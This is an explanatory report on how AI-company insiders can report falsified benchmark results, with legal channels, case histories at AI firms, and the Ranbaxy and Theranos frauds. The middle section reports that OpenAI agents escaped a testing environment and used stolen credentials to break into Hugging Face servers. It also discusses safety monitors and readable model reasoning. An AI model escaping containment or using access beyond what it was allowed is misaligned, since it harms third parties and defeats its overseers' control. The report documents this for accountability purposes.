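The SEC can demand logs, draft tables and staff messages, and can question people under oath, so it is much better than a hotline at proving that executives knew a score was false. But the case must have a connection to investors, SEC staff may not know how AI evaluations work, and the agency gets too many tips to investigate them all. A useful tip would state which investors saw the 70% figure, what the log shows and where the log is.

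The SEC accepts anonymous tips, but an anonymous whistleblower who wants an award must file through a lawyer. The SEC must generally keep a whistleblower's identity confidential, but may have to reveal it to the accused company if the case leads to a public proceeding.

State attorneys general can also demand documents, and can act on deceptive advertising as well as investor fraud. On 17 September 2026, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, urged AI workers to report unsafe or illegal practices. FingerLakes1.com's *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026) explains that anyone with inside knowledge can report through her office's online portal, including anonymously. The appeal did not name a company or an investigation. In November, James set up a unit to protect New Yorkers from AI harms, according to Compliance Week's *New York AG launches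 AI enforcement unit* (2026).

New York Attorney General Letitia James's office can already pursue fraud, so it could investigate a company that misled customers with a false coding score. Her office's portal will become more useful for reporting false safety claims once the RAISE Act takes effect in January. IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk, points out that employees can't sue under the Act themselves. They must rely on James to enforce it.

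Using the portal doesn't ensure protection from retaliation, so an engineer should first ask a lawyer whether Labor Law 740 requires them to warn their employer.

In California, OpenAI's policy directs staff to the state attorney general's hotline to report violations of SB 53 and potentially catastrophic safety issues. People who work with developers of general-purpose models can also report through the EU AI Office's anonymous tool.

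Congressional committees can subpoena documents and witnesses, but an individual member can only ask for them. According to Whistleblower Network News' *New York’s Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers*, five senators wrote to Sam Altman in July 2024 to demand information after insiders complained to the SEC about OpenAI's agreements. Such letters attract attention even when they can't force an answer. Congress is less suitable for reporting a single inflated score, because a committee can't order a correction or give a dismissed engineer their job back, and a member's staff may want to use the information publicly.

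### Benchmark maintainers, evaluators and journalists

The organisation that maintains a benchmark can remove a score or ban a company, as ImageNet's organisers did with Baidu's team. It may hold records of every version submitted if companies send their models to its server, but if the company ran the test itself, the maintainer has no special access to the test log and can't demand it.

A maintainer can still help the engineer by rerunning the test on the released version at the engineer's suggestion. The rerun should produce a score near 60% and prompt questions about the advertised 70%, but it would not show who chose the wrong version or why.

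An external evaluator understands the tests and may have results that contradict the company's. But companies control much of its access. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, OpenAI said it had given evaluators a version of its model without safety training or filters for more than two weeks. Evaluators generally need OpenAI's approval to publish what they found before release, and OpenAI has the final say over what appears in its own report on the model. METR, a non-profit evaluator, published after OpenAI's review and said the review had not changed its conclusions.

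An evaluator that receives a tip may be able to recognise a false result but unable to publish its evidence quickly. It also cannot compel the company to hand over logs, and it may fear losing access to future models. Staff who contact evaluators without permission also take a risk. OpenAI's policy treats unauthorised disclosure to third parties as misconduct, and how far such contact may go is already in dispute.

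One evaluator, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the US Commerce Department and has tested OpenAI's models. Its staff are federal officials, so the trade-secret immunity should cover a confidential report to them, unlike one to METR.

Journalists can publicize a false score when everyone else ignores it. They can look for other witnesses and ask the company to respond, but they can't force it to produce a log. Many will protect a source's name, and some states' laws help them, but a detail in the story may still identify the source. Few laws protect the source's job. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* notes that companies sometimes dispute whether a journalist's source is a whistleblower or just a disgruntled employee.

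### Anonymous, confidential and named reports

The recipient of an anonymous report doesn't know who sent it, while the recipient of a confidential report knows but agrees not to tell others. If a court orders the recipient to name the sender, only the recipient of a confidential report can do so.

Keating, a contributor to Corporate Compliance Insights, links the rise in anonymous reports to fear of retaliation and job insecurity, and expects the rise to continue (*Increased Anonymous Reporting is a Signal Compliance Leaders Cannot Ignore*, 2026). But the details that strengthen a report often help identify its sender. Suppose 40 people could open the evaluation log, but only four attended the meeting where a manager chose the tuned version's score. Describing the meeting narrows the possible senders from 40 to four. If the report leaves the meeting out, it shows that the score was misleading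 but not that anyone intended to mislead.

Anonymity makes a retaliation case harder to prove, because the company can argue that it did not know who sent the report. Someone who reports anonymously should keep the case number and a copy of what they sent, provided it contains no confidential files, so that they can later prove the report was theirs.

A confidential report to a regulator is often the best compromise, because investigators can ask the engineer to explain the log and judge the engineer's credibility, while the company may never learn who made the report. A named report inside the company gives the least secrecy but the clearest evidence that managers knew about the complaint before any dismissal. It makes most sense when the company could easily guess who made the report anyway.

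### Keeping a lawful record

Memories fade and companies delete files, so an engineer should write down what happened soon afterwards. An invented note might read:

> 3 March, 2:10 pm. In run 4417, the released version passed 300 of 500 tasks (60%). T. told P. and me to put the tuned version's 70% in the launch table. I asked about adding a note and T. said no. The log is in the shared evaluation folder. I have not copied it.

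This gives an investigator a date, a model version, two possible witnesses and the location of the log. It also includes only what the engineer saw and heard. "T. wants to defraud investors" would be a guess, and could make the engineer look careless if T. turned out to have a different motive.

Even this note contains confidential information. If the engineer keeps it on a work laptop, the company can read it and can cut off access to it on the day of a dismissal. If the engineer keeps it on a personal device, the company may call that a leak. The engineer should ask a lawyer early where to keep notes, without using a work account to contact them. The engineer should also ask the lawyer before secretly recording anyone, because California generally requires everyone in a confidential conversation to consent to being recorded.

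Copying the log is much riskier. OpenAI's policy treats taking documents out of its computer systems as theft, "unless protected by law", and lists removing internal information as a security violation. Copying gives the company a separate reason to dismiss the employee. Even under the contributing-factor test, the company can win by proving that it would have dismissed anyone who copied those files. Download records can also reveal who sent an anonymous report.

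If the log is the only proof and the company seems likely to delete it, a lawyer can advise whether the law protects taking that one document or whether to ask a regulator to demand it quickly.

### Legal and technical help

AIWI connects insiders with specialist lawyers, some of whom work for free, and offers insiders grants for their defence. Psst.org, another non-profit, supports whistleblowers in the technology industry. An employee should ideally contact a lawyer before reporting anything serious, because the laws that protect them can depend on whether they tell the company or a regulator first.

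Lawyers may not know whether a testing practice is normal. Through AIWI's Third Opinion service, insiders can anonymously ask independent technical experts, whom AIWI and the insider choose together. The engineer could ask, "Is it normal to publish a tuned version's score without saying that customers get a different version?" This question doesn't identify the company or reveal anything from its logs. More detailed questions should go to the lawyer first, because the trade-secret immunity doesn't extend to technical advisers in general.

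In 2025, AIWI asked AI developers to publish their whistleblowing policies, and one of them sent it a cease-and-desist letter, according to The Information's *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy*. The article does not name the company.

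## What happened to AI insiders who objected, resigned or were dismissed

In 2025 and 2026, several people at AI companies resigned or lost their jobs after objecting to something their employer was doing. Their concerns ranged from suppressed research to the risk of human extinction, and hardly any involved test results.

### What an employee loses by resigning

The first thing an engineer loses by resigning is access to the evidence. While still employed, the engineer who finds 60% in the logs and 70% in the launch table can reopen the logs, ask who approved the table and see whether anyone corrects it. After resigning, they have only their memory and whatever notes they could lawfully keep. A regulator can still demand the logs, but the engineer will not know if the company deletes them.

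Leaving can also mean giving up unvested shares. An engineer granted $1.2 million in shares that vest evenly over four years would keep $450,000 and lose $750,000 by leaving after 18 months. Under many grants, no shares vest in the first year, so someone who leaves after a few months may get none.

Influence is harder to measure. An employee who objects in a launch meeting may be the only person there who would do so, and their replacement may not know there was anything to object to. Threatening to resign can achieve more than a report if the company badly needs the employee, but they lose that leverage once they leave.

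A former employee can speak more freely than a current one. The company can no longer fire them, and they can criticise it publicly as long as they don't reveal its confidential information. Many people give up this freedom by signing a non-disparagement clause when they leave. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign one when he left OpenAI.

People who resign usually can't sue for retaliatory dismissal unless they can prove constructive dismissal, which requires intolerable conditions. In *Turner v. Anheuser-Busch* (1994), the California Supreme Court held that the employer must have deliberately created or knowingly allowed those conditions, and that they must have been bad enough to make a reasonable person feel compelled to quit. Turner had complained of illegal conduct at the brewer and resigned years later, after a poor performance review. He lost because one bad review was not enough and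 because illegal conduct in a workplace does not by itself make a job intolerable.

An engineer in California who quits on learning that colleagues falsified a score would probably lose for the same reason, but one whose manager kept ordering them to sign a false safety result, and threatened them when they refused, would have a much better case.

Under British law, a resignation counts as a dismissal if the employer seriously breached the employment contract and the employee resigned because of it, without waiting too long. In *Malik v BCCI* (1997), a case about a bank that had collapsed amid fraud, the House of Lords accepted that running a dishonest business can breach an employer's duty not to destroy its employees' trust. An evaluator could try this argument against a company that systematically faked its safety tests, but one inflated coding score would probably not be enough. To win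 as a whistleblower, the evaluator would also have to show that their report was the main reason for the employer's breach.

Employees who resign can have less time to file a claim than they expect. In *Green v. Brennan* (2016), a discrimination case, the US Supreme Court held that the time limit for a constructive dismissal claim starts when the employee gives notice. If a court applied that rule to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's 180-day filing limit, an engineer who gave notice on 1 March and worked until the end of the month would have to file by 28 August.

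### The warnings at OpenAI

The most heavily reported dismissals of 2026 followed an accident that two OpenAI employees had broadly anticipated. Months earlier, they had emailed top executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a short version of a New York Times investigation, executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time. The employees said OpenAI added no security measures.

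In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The agents were looking for information they needed for a task, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

At the end of October, OpenAI said it had replayed the incident through its new monitors, which flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). This result lends some support to the two employees because it suggests that better monitoring could have given the company time to act. But a replay is an easy test if engineers designed the monitors with that breach in mind.

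The two employees complained that the tests were unsafe to run and did not allege that OpenAI had falsified the results. They remain anonymous, and no published report says that either was among the three researchers OpenAI dismissed that autumn.

### Three safety researchers lose their jobs

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) describes Korbak and Balesni as safety researchers who had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face breach, and Wang as a program manager on the safety team.

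Korbak's job is central to the dispute because he was the technical point of contact for METR, the non-profit evaluator OpenAI had asked to investigate the breach independently. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, reports that METR and another safety group, Redwood Research, got six days inside the company. Investigators with so little time depend on their contact to find the right records and explain them. It can be hard to explain a record properly without disclosing something the company would rather keep private.

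OpenAI's first explanation was that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". On 8 October the three replied in a published four-page letter to the company's Safety and Security Committee and two of its advisory bodies. They denied dealing with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. They also denied being behind a 1 September article in The Information that reported concerns that OpenAI's new Astra model was harder to monitor.

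Each of them also described on X what OpenAI had told them:

- Korbak wrote that the company's head of safety told him, with nothing in writing, that he was losing his job because of the way he had communicated with METR. He got no details of what he had said wrong, or when. A security guard then took his badge and walked him out. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
- Balesni wrote that on his exit call OpenAI said it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied.
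- Wang wrote that OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said the company had given her access for recruiting, and that she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but nobody did. When she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she told the executive within minutes.

Balesni had been working on a commitment between AI companies to keep their models' reasoning readable. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor that reads it may catch a model planning something harmful. In the letter, the researchers wrote that board members and executives had supported this work, and that Balesni had kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

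The day after the letter appeared, OpenAI repeated that a "thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies. It told NPR that each of the three had broken its policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with the outside evaluators (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). In an internal memo, an unnamed research leader praised their contributions and added, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." But OpenAI did not directly answer when TechCrunch asked which policies they had broken, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026).

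According to reports later in October, OpenAI had checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reports that the company suspected the researchers of leaking model designs, and that the dismissals followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging an executive meeting room. The arrest may help explain why the company was so worried about leaks, but nothing published connects the engineer with the three researchers.

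### Weighing the two accounts

The disappearing messages are weak evidence for either side. Many people use the setting for ordinary privacy, and OpenAI had let Redwood study the breach, so contact with someone at Redwood was not suspicious in itself. But a company can reasonably want a record of what its staff tell outsiders about unreleased models, and the setting deletes that record. Without the messages, the researchers also can't easily prove that they shared nothing confidential.

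OpenAI's explanation has been consistent but vague, and the company has never said publicly what information anyone mishandled. It may have good reasons, such as not wanting to disclose the same secrets again, but it could have named the policies without revealing any secrets. The researchers' account is more specific, though it describes private conversations that only OpenAI could confirm.

The timing of the dismissals looks bad for OpenAI. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch 2026, with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah) points out that on 12 September Sam Altman called giving outside evaluators "employee-like access" a great idea. About two weeks later OpenAI's president signed a White House accord that committed companies to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, and two days after that OpenAI dismissed the researchers. The writers are not neutral, because they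 help AI whistleblowers. OpenAI's conduct also isn't necessarily contradictory, since a company can welcome evaluators through an official channel and still punish staff who go around it. This defence is weakest for Korbak, because he was part of the official channel.

All three had also posted about safety on X in September, and Wang had coined the term "pacing" for slowing development so that safety work can catch up. In July more than a thousand staff at leading AI companies had signed an open letter calling for such a slowdown. It counts slightly in OpenAI's favour that it had many others to choose from if it wanted to punish such views, although dismissing three well-known people would be enough to frighten the rest.

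The researchers say it frightened them and that former colleagues have become afraid to speak. This is plausible, but no survey or count of internal reports is available to test it. The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a reason to end its work with METR. OpenAI replied that it was still committed to outside evaluators and agreed with the letter's recommendations. METR declined to comment on the dismissals.

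Neither side alleged that anyone had falsified a score. The dispute still matters for false results because outside evaluators often rely on staff to explain how the company ran its tests. An employee in Korbak's position who can't tell which answers might lead to dismissal has a strong reason to say less, which makes a false result easier to hide.

### The legal and political response

Charlie Bullock of LawAI, whom Nolan quotes, withheld judgement on whether OpenAI had acted rightly because he didn't know what information the employees had shared. But he knew of no law that protects disclosures to a private safety organisation, and thought there probably shouldn't be one.

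Balesni called the dismissals "pretextual", but a false reason for a dismissal is not enough to win a whistleblower case. The researchers would need to show that they had made a protected report, such as a warning to a manager that OpenAI was breaking the law or its published safety framework, and that the report contributed to their dismissal. Working to keep models' reasoning readable does not obviously count as such a report, even if it annoyed executives. Evidence of a catastrophic danger would have been safer to report to the federal evaluator, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, than to METR, because SB 53 protects covered employees who report to a federal authority.

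On 29 October Greg Casar, a Democratic representative from Texas, and 19 other House Democrats responded with a letter to Altman. They asked him to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information, and to answer 11 groups of questions by 13 November. They wanted to know what the three had shared and with whom, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. They also complained that OpenAI's reply to an earlier letter, dated 31 August, had left out the two employees' warnings about monitoring. It is unclear whether OpenAI met the deadline.

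California's attorney general sent OpenAI an investigative subpoena in the same week as the dismissals, and the Federal Trade Commission began investigating safety practices at OpenAI and Anthropic. Nolan describes the subpoena as part of an inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and risks, and neither investigation appears to be about the dismissals. But investigators looking into the Hugging Face breach could demand the emails in which the two employees warned about it. No lawsuit by the three researchers appears in the published coverage.

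### A dismissal with two explanations

OpenAI had already faced a similar accusation in January 2026, when it dismissed a senior safety executive. The Wall Street Journal identified her as Ryan Beiermeister, a vice-president who led work on product policy. She had opposed a planned "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT hold sexual conversations, and doubted that the company could keep such material from teenagers.

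Sayidali and colleagues write that OpenAI fired her within weeks of these objections. OpenAI said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee and that her departure was unrelated to the concerns she had raised. She denies discriminating against anyone.

No public evidence settles which explanation is right. The dismissal came a few weeks after the objection, which suggests a link, but product policy executives object to things regularly, so almost any dismissal would follow an objection. OpenAI's stated reason rests on an internal complaint that outsiders can't examine.

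California's general whistleblower law wouldn't protect her for opposing a lawful product, which is a disagreement about policy, but it might protect her if she had warned that the product would expose children to illegal material. If it did, and the warning contributed to her dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove that it would have dismissed her over the discrimination complaint alone.

An engineer who reports a false score could face the same difficulty. The company may justify firing the engineer with an accusation unrelated to testing, and future employers may hold it against the engineer even if it is untrue.

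### Research that staff thought dishonest

Two cases from 2025 are closer to evaluation misconduct because the insiders objected to what a company was telling the public about its own research.

Tom Cunningham, an economist, left OpenAI's economic research team in September 2025. WIRED reported in December that he had told colleagues in a parting message of a growing tension between doing rigorous analysis and serving as an advocacy arm for the company. Other sources told WIRED that OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish work on the harm AI might do to the economy.

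Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, responded in an internal memo, arguing that the company should build solutions to hard problems as well as publish research about them, because it was putting AI into the world. A spokesperson defended the team's work as rigorous. Kwon and Cunningham both describe a team that was expected to do more than report its findings, but they disagree about whether that is a problem.

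Cunningham's concern was about which findings were published, and he did not accuse anyone of inventing figures. Selective publication can mislead readers just as badly. If a team does ten sound studies, four of which find that AI destroys jobs, and the company publishes only the other six, every published number is correct but the overall picture is wrong. An outsider could check for this by comparing the studies the team started with those it published, but OpenAI has not released a list of the studies started. Cunningham later joined METR, so his objection does not seem to have ended his research career.

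The other case concerned the Chinese technology company Huawei. In early July 2025 an anonymous group called HonestAGI published an analysis of Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE model. The group measured how the spread of values in the model's attention layers changed from one layer to the next. The pattern had a correlation of 0.927 (1 would be a perfect match) with that of Qwen 2.5-14B, a model from Huawei's rival Alibaba. The group concluded that Huawei had built its model from Alibaba's.

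Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab, which develops Pangu, denied this, saying it had not made the model by further training another company's model and had followed the licences for the open-source code it used. Shortly afterwards, an anonymous author who claimed to work on the Pangu team posted a long letter on GitHub, alleging that colleagues had taken Qwen models, altered them and presented them as Huawei's own work. Like the Llama 4 poster, this person wrote that they had asked for their name to be taken off technical reports.

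In its denial, Huawei responded to HonestAGI's analysis but not to the letter's more detailed claims. The correlation is suggestive, but its weight as evidence depends on how often separately trained models with similar designs develop similar patterns. The letter offers an inside account without supporting documents. Huawei could do most to settle the question by showing independent experts the saved versions of the model from the start of its training. A model trained from scratch begins with random values and improves gradually, while one adapted from Qwen would be competent almost immediately. No such inspection has become public, and nobody has confirmed who wrote the letter.

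Even if the allegation is true, Pangu's benchmark scores could be accurate, because the model would still have answered the questions. The deception would be about who created the model's abilities and whether Huawei could train such a model from scratch on its own chips. Investors and government customers might care more about that than about a few benchmark points.

### Jacob Coxon's warning

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after four months as a researcher, giving up his equity. On 8 September he wrote on X that AI developers sincerely think their technology "could kill us all" before the decade is over. NPR reports that the Hugging Face breach, a failure at OpenAI, contributed to his decision.

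Several current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with Coxon, including the researchers Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks. Their support is useful evidence for the part of his claim about what AI developers believe. It is much weaker evidence that the belief is correct, since none of them offered a test result or internal document showing how likely such a disaster is.

Solender (2026) reports in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, called for urgent action within days. Senator Bernie Sanders said he and Casar would introduce a bill to pause advanced AI, and Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a special committee. Republican leaders, who controlled both chambers, gave no sign that they considered the matter urgent, and the House had only four working days left before the election. One senior Democrat told Solender anonymously,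 "I think he's wrong."

Coxon then agreed to testify at a New York City Council hearing on 5 October (The Straits Times, *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing*, 2026). Anthropic planned to send Logan Graham, who leads the team that tests its models for dangerous abilities. One of the bills before the council would give whistleblowers a share of the penalties that AI companies pay after reported violations. This could help someone who exposes a false score that breaks the law, but not someone like Coxon, who did not report a violation.

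Anthropic had little reason to deny the substance of what Coxon said, since it had warned in the filing for its own stock-market listing that AI could pose existential risks to humanity. Coxon disagreed with the company about whether to keep building the technology despite that risk, and an employee can argue about that in public without revealing any secrets. An engineer who wants to expose a false score has to be more specific, and the proof is usually in a confidential log.

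### The cases compared

| Case | Allegation | Evidence offered | Named? | Company's answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two OpenAI employees, 2026 | Poor monitoring of models during testing | Emails that the New York Times saw | No | Tests had to move quickly to meet release dates | No extra security, according to the employees; the Hugging Face breach came months later |
| Korbak, Balesni and Wang, OpenAI, 2026 | Dismissal on false grounds, which discourages safety work | Their own accounts of their work and exit conversations | Yes | They broke rules on sensitive information | Questions from 20 House Democrats; no reported lawsuit |
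| Beiermeister, OpenAI, 2026 | Inadequate protection of children in a planned product | Mainly press accounts of her objections | Yes | Dismissed for sexual discrimination, which she denies | Cause of the dismissal still disputed |
| Cunningham, OpenAI, 2025 | Pressure on economic research to serve the company's interests | A parting message; other insiders' accounts | Yes | The research is rigorous, and the company must also build solutions | Left and joined METR |
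| Pangu letter, Huawei, 2025 | Rebranding of a competitor's models | An insider's account; a separate statistical analysis | No | Denied copying, before the letter appeared | No public independent inspection |
| Coxon, Anthropic, 2026 | Developers are building something they think could kill everyone | His own account; agreement from colleagues | Yes | Its own filing acknowledges existential risk | Calls for action in Congress |

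Cunningham's departure and the Pangu letter raise questions about research integrity, but neither is about a falsified model evaluation. The two employees' emails were about how OpenAI ran its evaluations, and the three dismissals were about how freely staff could talk to an evaluator. Beiermeister and Coxon had broader safety concerns. The anonymous Llama 4 post is the only one of these accounts in which a departing insider objected to a plan to inflate benchmark scores, and nobody has verified that its author worked at Meta.

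These are also only the cases that became public. Someone who persuades a manager to correct a table has no reason to tell a journalist, and someone who leaves quietly after signing a non-disparagement agreement may not be able to. The public record therefore probably understates how often internal objections succeed and omits many of the people who gave up.

Attention has not gone to the people with the most checkable evidence. The two OpenAI employees gave a specific written warning months before the breach, but the public learned of it only after the harm had occurred. Coxon offered no new documents, yet he had Congress's attention within three days. His claim was far larger and anyone could understand it, whereas understanding a complaint about monitoring or a benchmark requires knowing how the tests work.

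## Whistleblowers on falsified tests and misleading claims in other industries

No insider has yet publicly proved that an AI company falsified its test results. Insiders helped prove that a drug maker and a blood-testing company had falsified theirs, and outside engineers exposed a car maker that had done the same. Former employees of two social media companies accused them of misleading investors in public statements.

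### Ranbaxy's invented drug tests

Ranbaxy was India's largest drug maker and sold generics, which are cheaper copies of brand-name medicines. To get a generic approved, a company has to show that the body absorbs it much as it does the original and that it stays stable until its expiry date. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) relied on companies to supply honest data.

*Dirty medicine* (Eban, 2013) describes how the fraud at Ranbaxy came to light inside the company. In 2004 the World Health Organization found that a contractor testing Ranbaxy's AIDS drugs had reported identical results for different patients. Rajinder Kumar, the head of research, then asked Dinesh Thakur, an engineer who managed research information, to check the rest of the company's products. Thakur gave each of his project managers a region and had them compare the company's manufacturing data with what it had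 told regulators.

Within ten days they had enough for a first report to the chief executive. Ranbaxy had sold 163 approved products in Brazil since 2000 and had fully and accurately tested only eight of them. In many other countries it had submitted invented data or data from a different product.

Company scientists also told Thakur's team that they had been ordered to substitute brand-name drugs for Ranbaxy's own in some absorption tests. These tests compared the brand-name drugs with themselves, so they provided no evidence about the drugs Ranbaxy's patients were buying.

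Kathy Spreen, an executive in Ranbaxy's US office, became suspicious without seeing any internal records, because the absorption curves for two of the company's drugs almost exactly matched the brand-name curves. Even two batches of the same drug normally differ slightly. She asked repeatedly for the underlying data and got only excuses. She quit in June 2005, after trying for more than a year to persuade executives to follow the rules.

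Kumar took the findings to five directors in late 2004. He reported in his slides that more than 200 products in more than 40 countries had some data "fabricated to support business needs". He proposed withdrawing the affected drugs, repeating the tests and telling regulators, and said he would resign if he didn't get the authority to do it. The directors were silent, and he resigned within two days. Ranbaxy then publicly withdrew seven AIDS drugs that the contractor had tested, which won it some praise, but executives decided not to disclose the other problems.

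Thakur stayed at Ranbaxy but lost his protector. Internal auditors spent ten weeks going through his department, and in April 2005 the company accused him of looking at pornography at work. He says he found that Ranbaxy's IT department had planted the evidence. He showed the company what he had found and resigned.

Four months later Thakur wrote to regulators in several countries under a false name, posing as a scientist whom Ranbaxy was forcing to falsify data. Nobody replied. He then wrote directly to the head of the FDA, and an official asked him to join a conference call. Thakur had hoped to tell regulators where to look without getting further involved, but they needed someone who could answer questions.

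The FDA found Thakur credible and ordered urgent inspections, but gave Ranbaxy almost three months' notice. In January 2006 he passed on a warning from former colleagues that senior managers were at the factories producing documents for the inspectors to find. The inspectors still found serious problems in February, including a written procedure that allowed staff to discard raw data. They also took samples of an acne drug, which broke down long before its expiry date. FDA inspectors had given the same factory a clean report in December 2004. This time they found the problems because they knew from Thakur's information where to look.

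Enforcement was slow. The FDA gave Ranbaxy six new approvals in the nine months after Thakur first contacted the agency. In September 2008 it restricted imports of 30 of the company's drugs, 11 of which it had approved since hearing from him. Thakur didn't have a lawyer until 2007, when he filed a confidential suit on the government's behalf under the False Claims Act.

In May 2013, Ranbaxy's US subsidiary pleaded guilty to felony charges, and the company agreed to pay $500 million. HHS OIG's *Generic Drug Manufacturer Ranbaxy Pleads Guilty and Agrees to pay $500 Million* (2013) divides this into $150 million in criminal fines and forfeiture and $350 million to settle civil claims. Thakur received about $48.6 million, or 21% of the federal government's $231.8 million share of the civil settlement, according to figures from the law firm Skadden (2013).

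Prosecutors charged no executives. Eban also reports that the FDA had let Ranbaxy keep a head start in selling generic Lipitor, a cholesterol drug, which brought in $600 million in sales in six months. Although this figure is sales rather than profits, it makes the penalty look less severe.

The award came almost eight years after Thakur's first email. In that time he lost his job, pieced together consulting work, and hired round-the-clock guards for his home because he feared for his family. He later built a consulting firm with 300 employees. Few people could wait that long, and he could not have known in 2005 that he would receive any award.

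### Theranos and the deleted results

Theranos, a Californian start-up, claimed that it could run accurate blood tests on a few drops from a finger prick. It began selling tests in Walgreens pharmacies in 2013. Only 12 types of test ever ran on its own device, the Edison, according to the Ninth Circuit's *Order and Amended Opinion* (2025), which upheld the fraud convictions of founder Elizabeth Holmes and her deputy, Ramesh "Sunny" Balwani. Theranos ran the rest on other manufacturers' machines. At demonstrations, an Edison or a newer prototype appeared to analyse a visitor's blood while staff secretly tested some of the samples elsewhere.

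Erika Cheung joined the laboratory in October 2013, soon after graduating. She ran quality-control checks, which test whether a machine's result for a sample with a known value falls within an acceptable range. She later testified that about one check in four failed. According to Fox Business' *Elizabeth Holmes trial*, she also testified that staff often got around failures by deleting outliers, although the laboratory had no definition of an outlier and nobody assigned to identify them.

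Suppose a laboratory tests a machine on a sample with a true value of 20 and accepts an average reading between 18 and 22. Six readings of 19, 20, 20, 21, 29 and 30 average 23.2, so the machine fails. If someone deletes the two highest readings, the average is exactly 20 and the machine passes. Staff may have good reasons to exclude a reading, but they need a rule for doing so before they see the result. The same applies to an AI engineer who drops crashed or disappointing runs from an evaluation.

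Tyler Shultz, another recent graduate, had similar worries. Shultz said his team tried a syphilis test on themselves and more than 20% of them got a false positive, but the company approved the test anyway (Smith, 2025, *Inside a Whistleblower's Ordeal*).

Laboratories must also take proficiency tests, in which an outside programme sends samples and compares each laboratory's results. Mark Pandori, a laboratory director at Theranos, testified that the company ran these tests on other manufacturers' machines even though it ran patients' samples on its own machines. When staff ran the same samples on both, the results differed considerably. Theranos was therefore graded on different machines from those it used for many patients, which resembles Meta's use of a specially tuned version of Llama on LMArena's leaderboard.

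Cheung raised her concerns with colleagues, managers and finally Balwani, who asked what qualified her to raise them and whether she wanted to work there. Shultz went to Holmes, who referred him to a vice-president. In April 2014 he emailed Holmes five dense paragraphs describing the problems, as BNN Bloomberg (2021) reported from the trial. Balwani replied that Shultz did not understand basic mathematics or statistics, and Shultz resigned. Cheung left the same month. The two had also explained the problems over dinner to Shultz's grandfather George, a former US secretary of state who sat on Theranos's board, but he did not believe them.

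In 2014 Shultz also emailed a complaint under a false name to New York officials who ran a proficiency-testing programme, according to Longreads (2016). He and Cheung later spoke to the Wall Street Journal, and in 2015 Cheung contacted the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that oversees medical laboratories. *Health Regulators Are Investigating Theranos's Blood Test Technology* (Weiss) attributes the investigations that followed to complaints by two former employees.

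CMS inspected the laboratory without warning in late 2015. CMS's *Proposed Sanctions* (2016) calls the visit a "recertification and complaint survey" and names no complainant, so Cheung's report probably contributed but may not have been the only cause. The inspectors found that the laboratory failed five main federal requirements and that its blood-cell testing put patients in immediate jeopardy.

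Two of their findings fit Cheung's account well. The laboratory had no quality-control procedure for the Edison before 15 May 2014, about a month after she left. *Federal Report Reveals Theranos Devices Often Failed Accuracy Requirements* (Keown, 2016) reports that 29% of the Edison checks in October 2014 fell outside Theranos's own acceptable range, close to Cheung's one in four. If that range was two standard deviations either side of the target, a common choice, a machine that worked properly would fail about 5% of checks.

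After the inspection, Theranos pointed out in a public statement that CMS had made no finding on the alleged cheating in proficiency tests. The best support for that allegation came years later, when Pandori testified under oath.

After the inspection, Theranos voided two years of Edison results and CMS revoked the laboratory's certificate, RAPS reports. In April 2017, CMS withdrew the revocation and cut the company's fine to $30,000 in a settlement, according to Grant's *Theranos in Hot Water with CMS*. In the criminal cases, a jury convicted Holmes of four counts of defrauding investors but acquitted her of defrauding patients. Another jury convicted Balwani of defrauding both. The judge sentenced Holmes to 135 months in prison and Balwani to 155, and ordered them to repay $452 million.

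Law360's *Justices Won't Hear Ex-Theranos Exec's Conviction Challenge* reports that the Supreme Court declined to hear Balwani's appeal. Holmes is due to move to a halfway house in August 2027, according to Faheid's *Elizabeth Holmes reportedly approved to move to halfway house next year* (2026).

One tactic Holmes used with investors would be easy to copy in AI. She admitted that she had personally put the logos of Pfizer and other drug companies on favourable reports about her device, which she then described as independent validation, although the companies had not validated it. An AI company could similarly present its own test results under an external evaluator's name, and investors would probably give them more weight than an ordinary table of results published at launch.

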